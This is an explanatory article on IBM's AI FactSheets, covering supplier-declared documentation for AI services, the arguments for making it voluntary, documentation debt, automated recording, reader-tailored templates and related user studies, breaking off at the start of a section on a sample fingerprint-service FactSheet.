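# Michael Hind's AI FactSheets and the criticisms of supplier-declared documentation

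## What is a FactSheet, and why did its authors make it voluntary?

A FactSheet is a document in which the supplier of an artificial intelligence (AI) service records what the service is for, how well it performs, how safe and secure it is, and how the supplier built it. Researchers at IBM proposed the idea in August 2018, borrowing it from manufacturing, where companies sign statements that their own products meet a standard. The researchers call the supplier who fills in a FactSheet its "producer" and the person who reads it before deciding whether to use the service its "consumer".

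Michael Hind, the first author of the original paper, is a computer scientist at IBM Research who came to the subject from programming languages. His IBM staff profile, *Michael Hind*, lists his field as AI governance and transparency. The projects it lists include two open-source toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360, and a commercial product that grew out of the FactSheets research.

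### Declarations and certificates

Hind, Mehta and colleagues (2018) modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity. Their paper, *Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity*, describes this as a document in which a supplier gives written assurance, with evidence, that a product meets specified requirements. It typically names the maker, identifies the exact version of the product, lists the standard tests with their conditions and results, and ends with the signature of a responsible person at the company. The supplier runs or arranges the tests, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes conformity under this system as "the responsibility of the supplier". The US telecommunications regulator, for example, accepts such declarations for certain digital devices.

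*Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for the field, defines a declaration as an attestation by the first party, the product's provider. It defines certification as an attestation by a third party, which must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user.

Hind and his co-authors illustrated the difference with American consumer goods. A maker of ordinary household products can often declare for itself that they comply with the safety rules. Toys were their example of a product for which a supplier's declaration is not enough, because makers of children's products must send them for testing to a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

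The example is not clean-cut, because the manufacturer or importer still writes and issues the certificate and is legally responsible for its accuracy. According to CPSC, the outside laboratory only supplies the test results. Federal law also requires the makers of many ordinary goods to test them and issue a certificate. Hind and colleagues described declarations as "often voluntary" and certifications as mandatory, but the ISO/IEC definitions don't cover whether either is compulsory. Who does the checking is therefore a separate question from whether the law requires the document. For FactSheets, Hind and colleagues chose to have suppliers test their own services and to make publishing the results voluntary.

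### The proposal

The August 2018 paper had seven authors and used the formal name, a supplier's declaration of conformity for AI services. The friendlier name was already in use when VentureBeat reported the launch. Its article described "voluntary factsheets" and quoted co-author Aleksandra Mojsilović, who compared them to nutrition labels on food. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, fourteen authors in all, published the revised version in IBM's own research journal in the summer of 2019. *FactSheets* made the short name official. Both papers list their authors alphabetically, so Arnold probably replaced Hind as first author only because the team grew.

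FactSheets were meant to solve a communication problem. Researchers were working on fairness, robustness and explainability, but the creator of an AI service had no regular way to tell customers what it had done about any of them. A trained model also leaves little that an outsider can read, unlike conventional software, which at least leaves design documents, flowcharts and test plans.

Both versions propose a long list of questions in five groups.

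| Group | What it covers | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | The supplier, the expected users and the tasks the service suits | What is the intended use of the service's output? |
| Basic performance | Test data, methods and results, including any tests by outsiders | On which datasets did the supplier test the service? |
| Safety | Unintended harm, including bias, unexplainable outputs and loss of accuracy as real-world data changes | Does the supplier know of any bias or ethical problem that could arise in use? |
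| Security | Deliberate harm, unsuitable uses and the protection of users' data | How could someone attack or abuse the service? |
| Lineage | The history of the training data and models, kept for a possible audit | When did the supplier last update the models? |

Hind and his colleagues offered the list of questions to start a discussion. They expected the right questions to depend on the setting, with more needed when the stakes were higher. They also wrote sample answers for two invented services, one that verifies fingerprints and one that finds trending topics on social media.

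Suppliers kept a good deal of discretion. They could skip questions that did not apply, and they could answer "Proprietary" in the statement of purpose. The authors gave the example of a company that sells fraud detection for health-insurance claims and does not want to reveal its algorithm. The company should still be able to name the general class of algorithm and supply sample outputs with explanations.

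Arnold and colleagues included a rule that a supplier could add new test results to a FactSheet but could not remove old ones. Any change to the service would require a new version of the document. A reader could then compare how the service performs in use with how it performed during development. The rule covers only results already in the document, so a supplier could leave out a bad result from the start without breaking it.

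### Why the document covers a whole service

Other researchers had already proposed standard documents for datasets, including "datasheets" and "nutrition labels". The IBM group chose to document whole services. They defined a service as a function that a customer uses over the internet by sending in data and getting a result back. One of their examples translates speech in one language into speech in another. It may use separate models to recognise speech, translate it, judge its tone and produce the new audio, each with its own training data, but the customer doesn't see the models or the data.

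Arnold and colleagues gave three reasons for documenting the service as a whole. First, application developers work with the service and never touch its parts. Second, those developers tend to know less about machine learning than the supplier's data scientists, which makes a standard form of communication more valuable. Third, safety engineers know that safe components can make up an unsafe system, and that a careful designer can sometimes build a safe system from unsafe components. A customer with good reports on all four models in the speech translator still wouldn't know how often the whole chain garbles a sentence unless someone had tested the models together.

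Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), have a narrower scope than FactSheets. They describe the intended uses and measured performance of a single trained model.

A supplier writing a FactSheet often buys some of its data or models from others and may not know how their makers produced them. Arnold and colleagues hoped that those makers would write their own FactSheets, which the final supplier could attach. They expected commercial pressure to bring this about, much as retailers pass their customers' demands back to their own suppliers.

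### The case for starting voluntarily

The 2018 version of the FactSheets paper proposed that the declarations be voluntary. The 2019 version changed this to "voluntary initially" and added a section explaining why.

The authors made FactSheets voluntary partly because nobody had settled which questions they should ask. Research groups used different measures of error and different ways of estimating them, and the authors knew of no standard method for testing how a service performs when real-world data drifts away from its training data. A single list of questions probably couldn't suit every service, because the facts that mattered would depend on context and industry. Suppliers, customers, standards bodies and civil society groups needed to discuss these problems first, and the authors wanted a voluntary period in which they could. This is the most convincing part of the case, because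 a legal duty to answer badly framed questions would have produced a lot of paperwork and little information. But it justifies only a delay, and the authors didn't say how long the delay should last or how to decide when it should end.

The authors drew their next premise from a survey of other industries. Independent agencies rate corporate bonds. Nobody rates shares that way, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the documents a company must file before selling them, and expects corrections. From cases like these the authors concluded that compulsory outside checking belongs in mature industries, where there is good reason to think that the requirements track safety. In a young industry, they warned, it "may unnecessarily stifle" development. The worry is reasonable. The American National Standards Institute's guide, *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, describes the same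 trade-off, in which excessive requirements raise costs and delay products, while weak ones leave buyers with too little confidence.

Still, the authors named no industry that early checks had stifled. Even if early checks can stifle an industry, that counts against compulsory outside checks, not against a law that makes suppliers publish the results of their own tests. American law already requires roughly this for many ordinary consumer goods. The authors' remaining arguments against this milder requirement were the unsettled questions and a general appeal to producers' freedom to innovate.

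The authors expected suppliers to publish FactSheets without a legal requirement, partly to win customers. They drew on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then keep them off the market, which lowers the average quality and then the price. The authors saw the same danger in AI services, where many business customers lack the expertise to judge what they are buying. A supplier could publish a FactSheet to show that its service is good, and customers would reward the supplier with their trust and money. This works only if buyers believe what they read. If the supplier of a poor service can write an equally attractive FactSheet at no risk, buyers still cannot tell good services from bad ones.

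The authors also expected peer pressure to spread FactSheets. Once enough suppliers published them, the others would look odd without one, and publishing would become a requirement in practice, though not in law. Their evidence for peer pressure was a 2017 field experiment on openness in local governments, which do not compete for customers as AI companies do. They also compared FactSheets to Energy Star, the label for energy-efficient appliances. That comparison is loose too, because a shopper can take in an energy-efficiency label at a glance, while a FactSheet runs to dozens of questions, many answered in prose. Neither paper included data on how AI buyers or suppliers would behave, so both market premises were forecasts.

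*U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, which Arnold and colleagues cited, also provides a way to test their case. Its page about first parties lists the conditions that favour a supplier's declaration. The risks from non-compliance should be low, penalties should deter, buyers should have efficient recourse, and the industry should be fast-moving with a history of compliance. AI in 2019 was fast-moving, but it could not have a history of complying with standards that did not yet exist, and a voluntary document brings no penalty of its own. Arnold and colleagues suggested that FactSheets could form the basis of service-level agreements, the contracts in which a supplier promises a certain quality of service, and this would give some buyers recourse. But the uses they had in mind included credit, court decisions and medicine, where the risks are not low. They allowed that independent certification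 might eventually follow, though probably only for the highest-stakes uses, for regulated business processes and enterprise applications, and for applications that originate in the public sector.

The 2019 paper also cites a critic of self-regulation, Paul Nemitz, an official in the European Commission's justice department. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Nemitz (2018) argued that companies are welcome to contribute to the debate on AI, but that ethics codes and self-regulation must not replace law. He was writing about AI governance in general and did not discuss FactSheets. One of his reasons was that parliaments should decide matters that touch fundamental rights, and a private code bypasses them. Another was that a code nobody can enforce will not settle a conflict between a company's interests and the public's. He pointed to building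 codes, type approval for cars and compulsory seat belts, which industry and motoring clubs had fought, as binding rules that had served people well.

Nemitz also attacked what he called the "infancy argument", the claim that a new technology is too young for regulation. He thought it had done great damage when legislators accepted it for the internet, and that it fitted AI even less well because some of the richest companies in the world were developing AI. His view directly challenges the premise about stifling a young industry. Arnold and colleagues reported the objection to self-regulation in one sentence and did not reply to it. They may have thought it needed little reply, since a FactSheet can exist alongside a law, and they expected FactSheets to help suppliers comply where an industry already had rules. Their proposal withstands Nemitz's objection if governments treat FactSheets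 as an addition to legislation, but is much harder to defend if anyone offers them as a reason to delay it.

Critics of voluntary AI documentation, most of whom do not single out FactSheets, have raised four complaints that also apply to FactSheets. They say that nobody outside the company checks the claims, suppliers gain by describing themselves favorably, developers delay writing the documentation until they have lost the facts, and few suppliers publish any. Hind and his co-authors gave three answers over the years. First, software would record most of the facts automatically. Second, producers would write the content for particular readers. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach into a working method. Third, precisely specified tests would let customers reproduce a supplier's results, and outside certification would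 follow in some cases.

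## Why are FactSheets hard to write, and has automation helped?

Developers who put off documenting a system find the job harder later, as memories fade and files go missing. Researchers call this growing burden documentation debt, after "technical debt", the programmers' term for the extra work a team faces later because it worked fast instead of well. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applied the existing term to the text that companies collect from the web to train language models, and a footnote cites a 2013 case study of software code by Nico Zazworka and colleagues. The paper used the term strictly, for datasets that are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. It recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget would cover.

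Researchers have written some of the missing documentation for public datasets. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) provided a retrospective datasheet for BookCorpus, a widely used collection of books, and identified several worrying features. For *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), researchers went through more than 500 articles and wrote short standard descriptions of over 200 datasets. Outsiders can do this work when they have access to the data, but they lack that access for a commercial AI service, so only the supplier can write the missing documentation behind a FactSheet.

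*A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024) is harsher on language-model companies, arguing that their documentation debt is intentional because they purposely avoid releasing information about their training data. But withholding good records is a different problem from never having kept any, and better recording tools would help only with the second.

### What happened when developers tried

Hind's group encountered the problem two years before Bender and Gebru's paper. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), Hind, Houde and colleagues interviewed six data scientists and then had developers write FactSheets for their own models.

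The six people had been in their jobs for between four months and twenty years, and half came from outside IBM's research and development organisation. Most could think of a use for a FactSheet. One had struggled to understand a model that others had built and that did badly on new data. Another had to explain a model's performance to a manager with no background in statistics.

The researchers recruited nine developers from within IBM for the writing exercise. Each received a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers, based on the list that Arnold and colleagues had published, and wrote one for a model of their own. The researchers told them to imagine a marketplace where users search for models and compare them, and let them add or remove questions. Six returned for a second session with only ten questions. Each worked for an hour alongside a researcher, who then went through the answers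 and asked for the reasoning behind them.

The developers liked the shorter form but still found it difficult and time-consuming to write. Knowing a model well could be a handicap, because they left out things that seemed obvious to them but would not be to a newcomer. They also struggled to say when people should not use their model.

Some model builders had forgotten what they did. For one FactSheet, the team needed to know how a data scientist had changed a table of training data before using it. The changes had cut the table, which had 1,000 rows, from 25 columns to 12. The team took several hours over two days to recover the details, even though the data scientist was still available to help, and succeeded only when they found the Python notebook (a file that mixes code with notes and results) containing the changes. Most commercial models use far more data, and their builders may have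 left the company.

Developers were also uneasy about recording facts that might reflect badly on the origin of their data, their testing or the fairness of their model. Most assumed that bias wouldn't be an issue and marked the question "not applicable", even where the researchers' follow-up questions showed that it might be. Hind and colleagues attributed much of this to developers' unfamiliarity with how bias could appear in their work. Even a developer who knows the standard measures might write that the data contains no protected characteristic, such as race, without checking whether another column, like postcode, reveals it.

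Nine developers at one company are a small sample, and the researchers gave no counts for most of their findings. But the participants worked for the company that invented FactSheets, had a researcher beside them in the second session, and all thought the idea valuable, so an outside supplier working alone would probably do worse.

### Recording facts as the work happens

Hind and colleagues noticed that people liked FactSheets partly because they believed software could capture much of the important information. The researchers' proposal for doing this starts from the fact that information about a model comes from many people. A business manager sets the model's purpose and the accuracy it must reach. A data steward knows where the data came from and how it is licensed. Data scientists and testers produce the scores. They all use different software, and the researchers thought that making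 everyone use one big system would interfere too much with how companies work.

They proposed a shared interface instead, which any tool could use to send information to a central store. It would work roughly like this:

1. A team registers its model with the store, which the researchers called a FactSheet Repository.
2. The team's tools post facts as events happen. When a training run finishes, for example, the training software can send the settings and the resulting score.
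3. Where software cannot supply a fact, the person doing the work types a short description on the spot, before the details slip away.
4. The store keeps each fact with the version of the model it describes, so old scores don't end up attached to a new one.
5. A template selects the facts that a particular reader needs and turns them into a document.

With such a system, the notebook could have recorded its changes to the 1,000-row table as it made them, and nobody would have had to search for the notebook. The record would show which 13 columns were removed, but not why, unless the data scientist had typed in a reason.

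Most subjects in a FactSheet have a part that software can record and a part that somebody has to think about.

| Subject | What software can record | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The version, the size and every change to it | Whether the data suits the task |
| Performance | Scores on a particular test set | Whether the test resembles real use |
| Bias | Chosen measures for chosen groups | Which groups to check, and which other variables could stand in for them |
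| Use | The number and timing of requests | What the model is for, and where it is unsuitable |

Hind and colleagues quoted a European Union checklist, then in its pilot stage, to show that some questions are well beyond what automatic capture can answer. One such question is whether the developers took precautions against people relying on the system too much. For questions like this, the researchers suggested clearer wording, sample answers and, where developers often choose "not applicable", a guided series of smaller questions. Someone would still have to write the answers, and the 2019 study did not test whether these aids improved them.

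Automatic recording could also make the developers' unease matter less, because a developer can't leave out a poor test result that the testing tool has already posted. But the templates and access rights that tailor a FactSheet to its reader also let a company decide what each reader sees, so a bad score could be in the store and never reach the customer.

Language models could write some of the prose. If the code and notebooks have survived, a current model could probably work out what happened to that table much faster than the data scientist did in 2019. If nobody recorded why the columns were removed, the model could only guess, and a fluent guess in a FactSheet is arguably worse than a blank because the reader can't tell it from a fact. The developer who marked bias "not applicable" would also have to be willing to correct a draft that said otherwise.

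### IBM's product and the public FactSheets

IBM turned the recording system into a commercial product. Analytics India Magazine reported that IBM planned to add automated documentation from the FactSheets research to Watson Studio, its software for building models, during 2021. According to BigDATAwire's *A Nutrition Label for AI* (2021), the product generated PDFs for knowledgeable readers such as data scientists and regulators.

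IBM's current product page, *AI Factsheets*, covers version 5.4.0. The software tracks a model's purpose, measured characteristics, and development and deployment history. It is intended for "validators and approvers", who check a model and decide whether it can go ahead. According to IBM's viewing guide, the factsheet for a model in use can show quality scores, fairness measures for monitored groups, changes in performance and request volume. Since version 5.3.0, IBM has supported the software only inside watsonx.governance, its larger package for managing AI models and their risks.

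In this product, the public declaration has mostly become an internal company record. The original proposal had suppliers writing for outside customers, but here the producer and the consumer will usually be colleagues. A company can export a factsheet as a report and publish it, but the software works just as well if it never does. An internal record still preserves facts while people remember them and gives an approver grounds for refusing a bad model, but it doesn't help outside buyers. The product page gives no figures on time saved or facts recovered, so we can't tell from it whether automatic recording has reduced documentation debt.

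IBM Research had a website called AI FactSheets 360. Hind listed it under the heading "My passion" on an undated presentation slide and described its contents as templates, methodology and automatic collection. It is unclear what happened to the site, and no notice of its closure has turned up. No count of the FactSheets that IBM published has turned up either. The nearest figure comes from Richards and colleagues, who said in 2020 that they had created FactSheets for nearly two dozen models but did not say how many were public.

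One public FactSheet described a model that sorts audio clips into categories. IBM's researchers based its first version on interviews with the data scientists who had built the model, according to the OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023). Even this public example therefore relied at first on what people remembered.

### Suppliers outside IBM

Other suppliers have filled in FactSheets, mainly because American local governments asked them to. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies led by the city of San José, released its own version in March 2024 for vendors to complete during procurement. The coalition then had more than 150 agencies, according to a Carnegie Endowment article (2024) co-written by a San José employee.

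The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* says it was heavily inspired by IBM's project, and it borrows the audio classifier as its worked example. The sample answer on bias is unusually frank in stating that voice and music dominate the training data and that nobody has evaluated what bias this might cause. The coalition keeps completed forms in a registry and warns vendors that it may make them public. By March 2025, Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* contained almost identical questions.

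Uptake was slower than the organisers had hoped. In June 2024 the GovAI Coalition (2024) named its first 13 vendors, said 40 more were in the process, and set a goal of 100 submitted FactSheets within twelve months. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also mention "hundreds of vendors" using the form, a figure that may include those who sent it directly to a city. The form is no longer entirely voluntary, since vendors who want to join the coalition or sell to its members now generally have to complete one first. This partly supports the IBM group's prediction that customers would create the demand, though these customers are governments acting together, and they had to ask vendors for the FactSheets.

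The contents of the 39 forms complicate the case for automation. Kuehnert and colleagues scored them from one to three on several subjects, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The vendors did best at explaining their products' purpose and limits, which takes human judgement, and 16 of the 39 got full marks. They did badly on the facts that software can most easily record. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images" that did not say what the images showed. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number.

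Missing records may explain some of these gaps. Many vendors build on another company's large model, such as GPT-4, and told the researchers that they couldn't describe its training data because they had no access to that information. Arnold and colleagues had hoped that companies further up the supply chain would provide their own FactSheets, but these vendors evidently had none to attach, and a vendor's recording software can't capture information that only another company holds.

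A vendor can still test its finished product even if another company made the model inside it. A company that names its performance measure but omits the score either hasn't run the test or doesn't want to publish the result. Automation would help only in the first case. Vendors also told the researchers that they feared revealing their methods to competitors, which is a reason to withhold facts even if they record them well.

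### What an automatic inventory finds

A much larger test of automatic documentation comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) analyzes 97,940 machine-generated inventories, each for a different model with more than 100 downloads, taken from a snapshot of nearly three million models.

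An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model and where it came from, in a format that other software can read. The team used a free generator from OWASP, a software-security organisation. It takes a model's name, gathers the information on the model's Hugging Face page, including the model card, and sorts it into fields. It then scores the result out of 100 for completeness. Each of five categories earns points in proportion to the share of its fields that the generator filled. Model-card information can earn up to 30 points, links to outside sources up to 10, and the other three categories up to 20 each. The generator deducts a percentage from the total if too many important fields are empty.

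The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The generator filled in every required field for every model, but those fields mostly identify the document itself. Average coverage of model-card information was only 19.51 per cent.

| Field | Share of inventories that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
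| Intended use | 0% |
| Performance metric | 0% |

The generator probably missed some of what developers wrote in the two categories where it found nothing, since thousands of developers are unlikely to have all left out the same things. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may have affected which fields appeared. The generator also made the opposite error, counting placeholder text as complete. Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were meaningful, and the rest were placeholders.

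The generator also differs from the IBM system that Hind and colleagues proposed, which would record events during development. The generator runs after the developers have finished and collects what they wrote. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against recording facts as they arise, but they do count against the idea that a company can skip the documentation and have software reconstruct it later.

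Technical limitations appeared in 49.04 per cent of the inventories for models whose developers had linked a research paper and named their datasets, compared with 7.16 per cent where developers had done neither. The same software produced both sets, so most of that gap probably comes from how much the developers had written down.

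## Does writing for particular readers make FactSheets more useful?

A developer can fill in every field of a FactSheet and still leave out what the reader needs. A buyer wants to know whether the service will work on her own data, a regulator whether it complies with the law, and a loan applicant whether it treated him fairly. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) analysed ethics guidelines, documentation schemes, earlier studies and ten model cards, and found that developers wrote mostly about what their models could do and how reliable they were, and tended to overlook fairness, user autonomy and explainability. According to *PASTA* (2026), which proposes a way to check AI systems against several policies at once, existing templates also emphasise technical capabilities over legal obligations.

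Simplifying the technical language isn't always enough to help readers understand a model. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation schemes and 22 studies of how such schemes work. In one of those studies, a significant proportion of people without technical training couldn't identify a model's basic purpose when they used its documentation to judge its risks. The review covers AI documentation in general, but Hind's group had seen a similar problem in 2019, when IBM developers left out information that seemed obvious to them.

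### The seven steps

Richards and colleagues responded with a method that begins with the reader. They argued that for FactSheets "one size does not fit all". A validator, who checks a model before its release, may need details of how the data scientists cleaned the data, while a business owner wants to know whether the model is doing its job. The researchers proposed a FactSheet template for each kind of reader, meaning a list of questions that the FactSheet must answer. A small team in the supplier's organisation designs the templates:

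1. The team asks likely readers about their work, their expertise and the decisions they will make with the FactSheet.
2. It asks the producers what they know about the model and which facts software could record.
3. It writes a template.
4. It fills in the template itself, as a rough trial.
5. The people who did the work fill it in properly. A data scientist answers the questions on training, for example, and a validator those on testing.
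6. Readers go through the result item by item, imagining that they are using it in their jobs. They point out what is missing, unnecessary or confusing, and rank the information by importance.
7. The team starts again for other readers.

The researchers expected teams to move back and forth between the steps. They suggested starting with a half-hour conversation with one person in each role.

### One model, two readers

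Richards and colleagues illustrated the method with an object detector, a model that finds and labels things in photographs. The detector came from IBM's open-source model catalogue and recognises 80 kinds of object, including people, cars and bicycles. The first reader they wrote for was a developer browsing the catalogue for a model to build into a product.

The researchers' second reader was a city's ethics board. They imagined that the developer had used the detector in a service for reporting property damage, and that the board had to decide whether the service was acceptable. People send in phone photographs of graffiti, broken glass or open hydrants, and the service uses the phone's location to dispatch a repair crew. The researchers drafted part of a template for the board.

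| Subject | Developer choosing the detector | City board judging the service |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Details of the model, with links to papers | Only the general class of model |
| Data | A description of the training and test data | The same, with details of how the data is distributed |
| Weak points | Circumstances in which the model performs poorly | Inputs that the service will handle poorly |
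| Bias | One of several performance measures | Every possible fairness problem, even if the data has no protected characteristics |
| Privacy | No question | How the service handles data and complies with EU privacy law |

Changing the reader matters most for the question on bias. Richards and colleagues suggested that crowded streets might make damage harder to detect, so richer, less crowded neighbourhoods would get more repairs. A developer comparing models in a catalogue would have little reason to think of that.

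Tailoring the questions to a reader doesn't supply the answers, though. The researchers published the developer's FactSheet in full but did not fill in the board's. Some of what IBM told the developer would help the board too. Even the mildest noise and blur that IBM tested made the detector's output much less stable, and the listed weak points include poor lighting and objects partly outside the picture. But the whole entry on how the detector performs on data unlike its training data reads "No domain shift evaluation occurred." On bias, IBM cited an outside study of gender in image captions and warned that nobody had fully evaluated other kinds of bias. The board would learn that a test was missing and have good reason to ask for one, but rewriting the FactSheet could not show whether the detector worked on photographs of crowded streets until somebody tried it on them.

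### Testing the entries and the prompts

Later in 2020, Piorkowski, González and colleagues examined the quality of IBM's published FactSheets in *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*. Hind was not an author, though Richards was. Thirty-five model builders at a large technology company made 125 assessments of 30 entries from six FactSheets, scoring them on nine qualities, including completeness, clarity and supporting evidence, from -2 ("very poor") to 2 ("very good").

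Most average scores were positive. The researchers left out one FactSheet's averages because it had too few ratings. In each of the other five, the least complete entry was the one on where the model performs poorly.

| Entry on poor performance | Completeness | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Audio classifier | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Object detector | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Weather forecaster | 0.3 | -0.8 |
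| Breast cancer detector | -0.7 | -1.0 |
| Text sentiment classifier | -1.0 | -1.4 |

Only three to six people rated each of these entries, and they disagreed widely about the one for the breast cancer detector. They were also specialists, so their scores don't show what a hospital buying that detector would have thought. Still, other model builders found some of these entries incomplete and short of evidence, which is a poor sign because a buyer needs to know where a model fails.

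The second part of the study tested whether writers could do better. Nineteen people each had 20 minutes to write one entry about a model they had recently finished. All received a description of an imagined reader, Carmen, who had six months' experience in data science and none with neural networks. Seven wrote without further help, six first looked at example FactSheets, and six first answered questions from the seven-step method about what Carmen would need to know.

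Three experienced writers of AI documentation, including one of the study's authors, judged the entries. They found no significant difference between the groups, and some hints that the questions about Carmen had made the entries worse. One participant described a model's purpose in a single sentence about a "GNN based model" without explaining that GNN stands for graph neural network. An evaluator thought Carmen would find the sentence incomprehensible.

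This result is disappointing for Richards and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the whole method fails. With six or seven people in a group, the experiment could have detected only a large improvement. Every group had also read a description of Carmen, so the experiment tested whether adding questions about a reader helped, and no group wrote without a reader in mind. Most importantly, the experiment left out the step in which actual readers complain about what they don't understand. The study therefore counts mainly against a minimal version of the method, in which a supplier reminds its developers to think of the reader but never consults one.

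### A trial in a healthcare organisation

Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, studied a healthcare AI organisation that used the full method on four models over three months. They held 17 interviews with 16 people, seven with the teams writing the FactSheets and ten with readers. The teams finished FactSheets for only two of the models, so readers judged only those two. One model helped investigators of fraud in Medicaid, the US health-insurance programme for people on low incomes, find relevant insurance policies. The other predicted patients' risk of dying during a hospital stay.

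The readers rated their agreement with statements about the FactSheet on a seven-point scale, for example that it had all the information they required. Scores were high for all seven qualities, including completeness and organisation. Nine of the ten readers thought the FactSheet was better than their earlier documentation. The tenth already knew the model and its existing documents, and saw no benefit.

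One writer's experience supports starting with the reader. He skipped that step to save time and filled in a FactSheet using an example on IBM's website, and his team then had to rewrite much of it. In five of the seven interviews with writers, participants said the method had helped them identify new documentation needs, such as regulatory requirements and the conditions for running the model.

The work took each writer between 6 and 24 hours per model, for a total of 39 hours on the fraud model and 33 on the mortality model, not counting the readers' time. Much of the time may go to consulting people. *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, the version of the method published in 2021, reports that early users at IBM spent roughly half their time collecting readers' comments and revising. The healthcare teams saved some effort by reusing the fraud model's template for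 the other three models.

Seven of the ten readers still found something missing:

- A business analyst wanted to know what counted as a good or bad score.
- A data scientist wanted a history of the model's evaluations.
- A product manager wanted prices and a list of existing customers.
- A reader who worked on regulation wanted the known risks and what the team had done to reduce them.

The missing risks are the most worrying gap, because nearly every reader needs to know about them. Piorkowski and colleagues thought the teams might have consulted readers too few times, with an average of only two rounds, or left things out to keep the document short.

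The study had no control group, which makes the high scores hard to interpret. Many participants praised the FactSheet for gathering scattered facts in one place, but an untailored document could have done that too. For each model, all the readers judged the same FactSheet, so the trial tested whether consulting several readers leads to a good shared document. It did not test separate documents for each reader. All three researchers had also helped devise the method.

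No outside buyer, regulator or patient took part in the trial. The paper lists two readers as "Customer" in one place, but elsewhere it describes their role as "Customer-Facing", and it says the participants belonged to the AI organisation. The 2021 paper had said the same method would apply to regulators and loan applicants, and had recommended involving affected communities in the design, but the trial tested neither idea. Winecoff and Bogen argue that documentation for internal use may not suit outsiders, who differ from colleagues in expertise and aims.

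### Tailoring and comparison

If every supplier writes its own questions, a buyer will struggle to compare two FactSheets. Hind himself and 12 co-authors made this criticism in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024), published through Harvard's Shorenstein Center. The paper proposes that AI documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust, with robust meaning that somebody keeps the document up to date. It cites FactSheets as a format whose custom questions make comparison difficult, and contrasts them with the Dataset Nutrition Label, whose fixed questions allow comparison but don't suit every dataset.

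The principles conflict in other ways. Chmielinski and colleagues pointed out that a test for cancer should miss as few cases as possible, whereas a spam filter can do as much harm by blocking good messages as by letting bad ones through. The most useful measure of performance therefore differs between the two. Readers also need different amounts of detail, and a document that gives an engineer enough may be too hard for everyone else to follow. Keeping documents current takes time away from other work.

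Tailoring also gives the supplier more control over what each reader learns. Its team chooses which readers to consult, writes the questions and decides which answers go into each version. Chmielinski and colleagues would let owners remove trade secrets and details that could harm their competitiveness, which leaves room for abuse. But they expected regulation to determine what suppliers must disclose. They also argued that documentation should be mandatory, which goes well beyond the "voluntary initially" approach of the 2019 FactSheets paper.

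To make FactSheets easier to compare, Hind and his co-authors propose a common top layer with specialised detail underneath. In the healthcare study, they found that some core facts from earlier FactSheets also suited medical models, including the model's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs. The teams then added fields for their own industry. Chmielinski and colleagues likewise proposed a base set of information for every system and suggested "layered" documents. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a separate scheme for documenting tests of AI, combines compulsory core questions with optional ones for much the same reason.

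The best evidence for a short top layer comes from a study of a different type of document. For *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant wrote two emails recommending or opposing an invented AI system, one after reading a short illustrated card and one after reading a full report. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates.

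Two of the researchers scored the emails out of five without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails based on the card averaged 3.33, compared with 2.12 for the report. All three groups did better with the card and finished sooner, though some participants found it too simple for a complex decision. The scores measured how well people used the information to argue for a recommendation, so they don't show that the card led to better decisions. But the same card helped three very different groups, which is a good reason to try one common summary before writing a separate document for each.

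A layered document should also be easier to maintain than several separate ones. Winecoff and Bogen warned that multiple versions can leave readers unsure which is authoritative, and that hurried staff may write all of them badly. They thought a single good document that staff regularly update may be more effective when time is short. A related problem arose with *TechOps* (2025), a set of linked templates for complying with the EU's AI Act. Users complained that they had to repeat information across the templates for data, models and applications.

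The common layer makes FactSheets comparable only if suppliers use the same one, and a supplier that designs its own can leave out awkward questions. Buyers can avoid both problems by writing the template themselves, as the American local governments in the GovAI Coalition did. Their form suits a particular kind of reader, and every vendor gets the same questions. A vendor can still answer vaguely or not at all, but it can't remove a question, so readers can easily see what is missing.

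## Can buyers rely on a declaration that nobody outside has checked?

A buyer can use a standard form to see which questions a supplier has skipped, but not to check whether the answers are true. The 2019 FactSheets paper includes a complete sample FactSheet for an invented fingerprint service, which is a good test case for this.

### The fingerprint service

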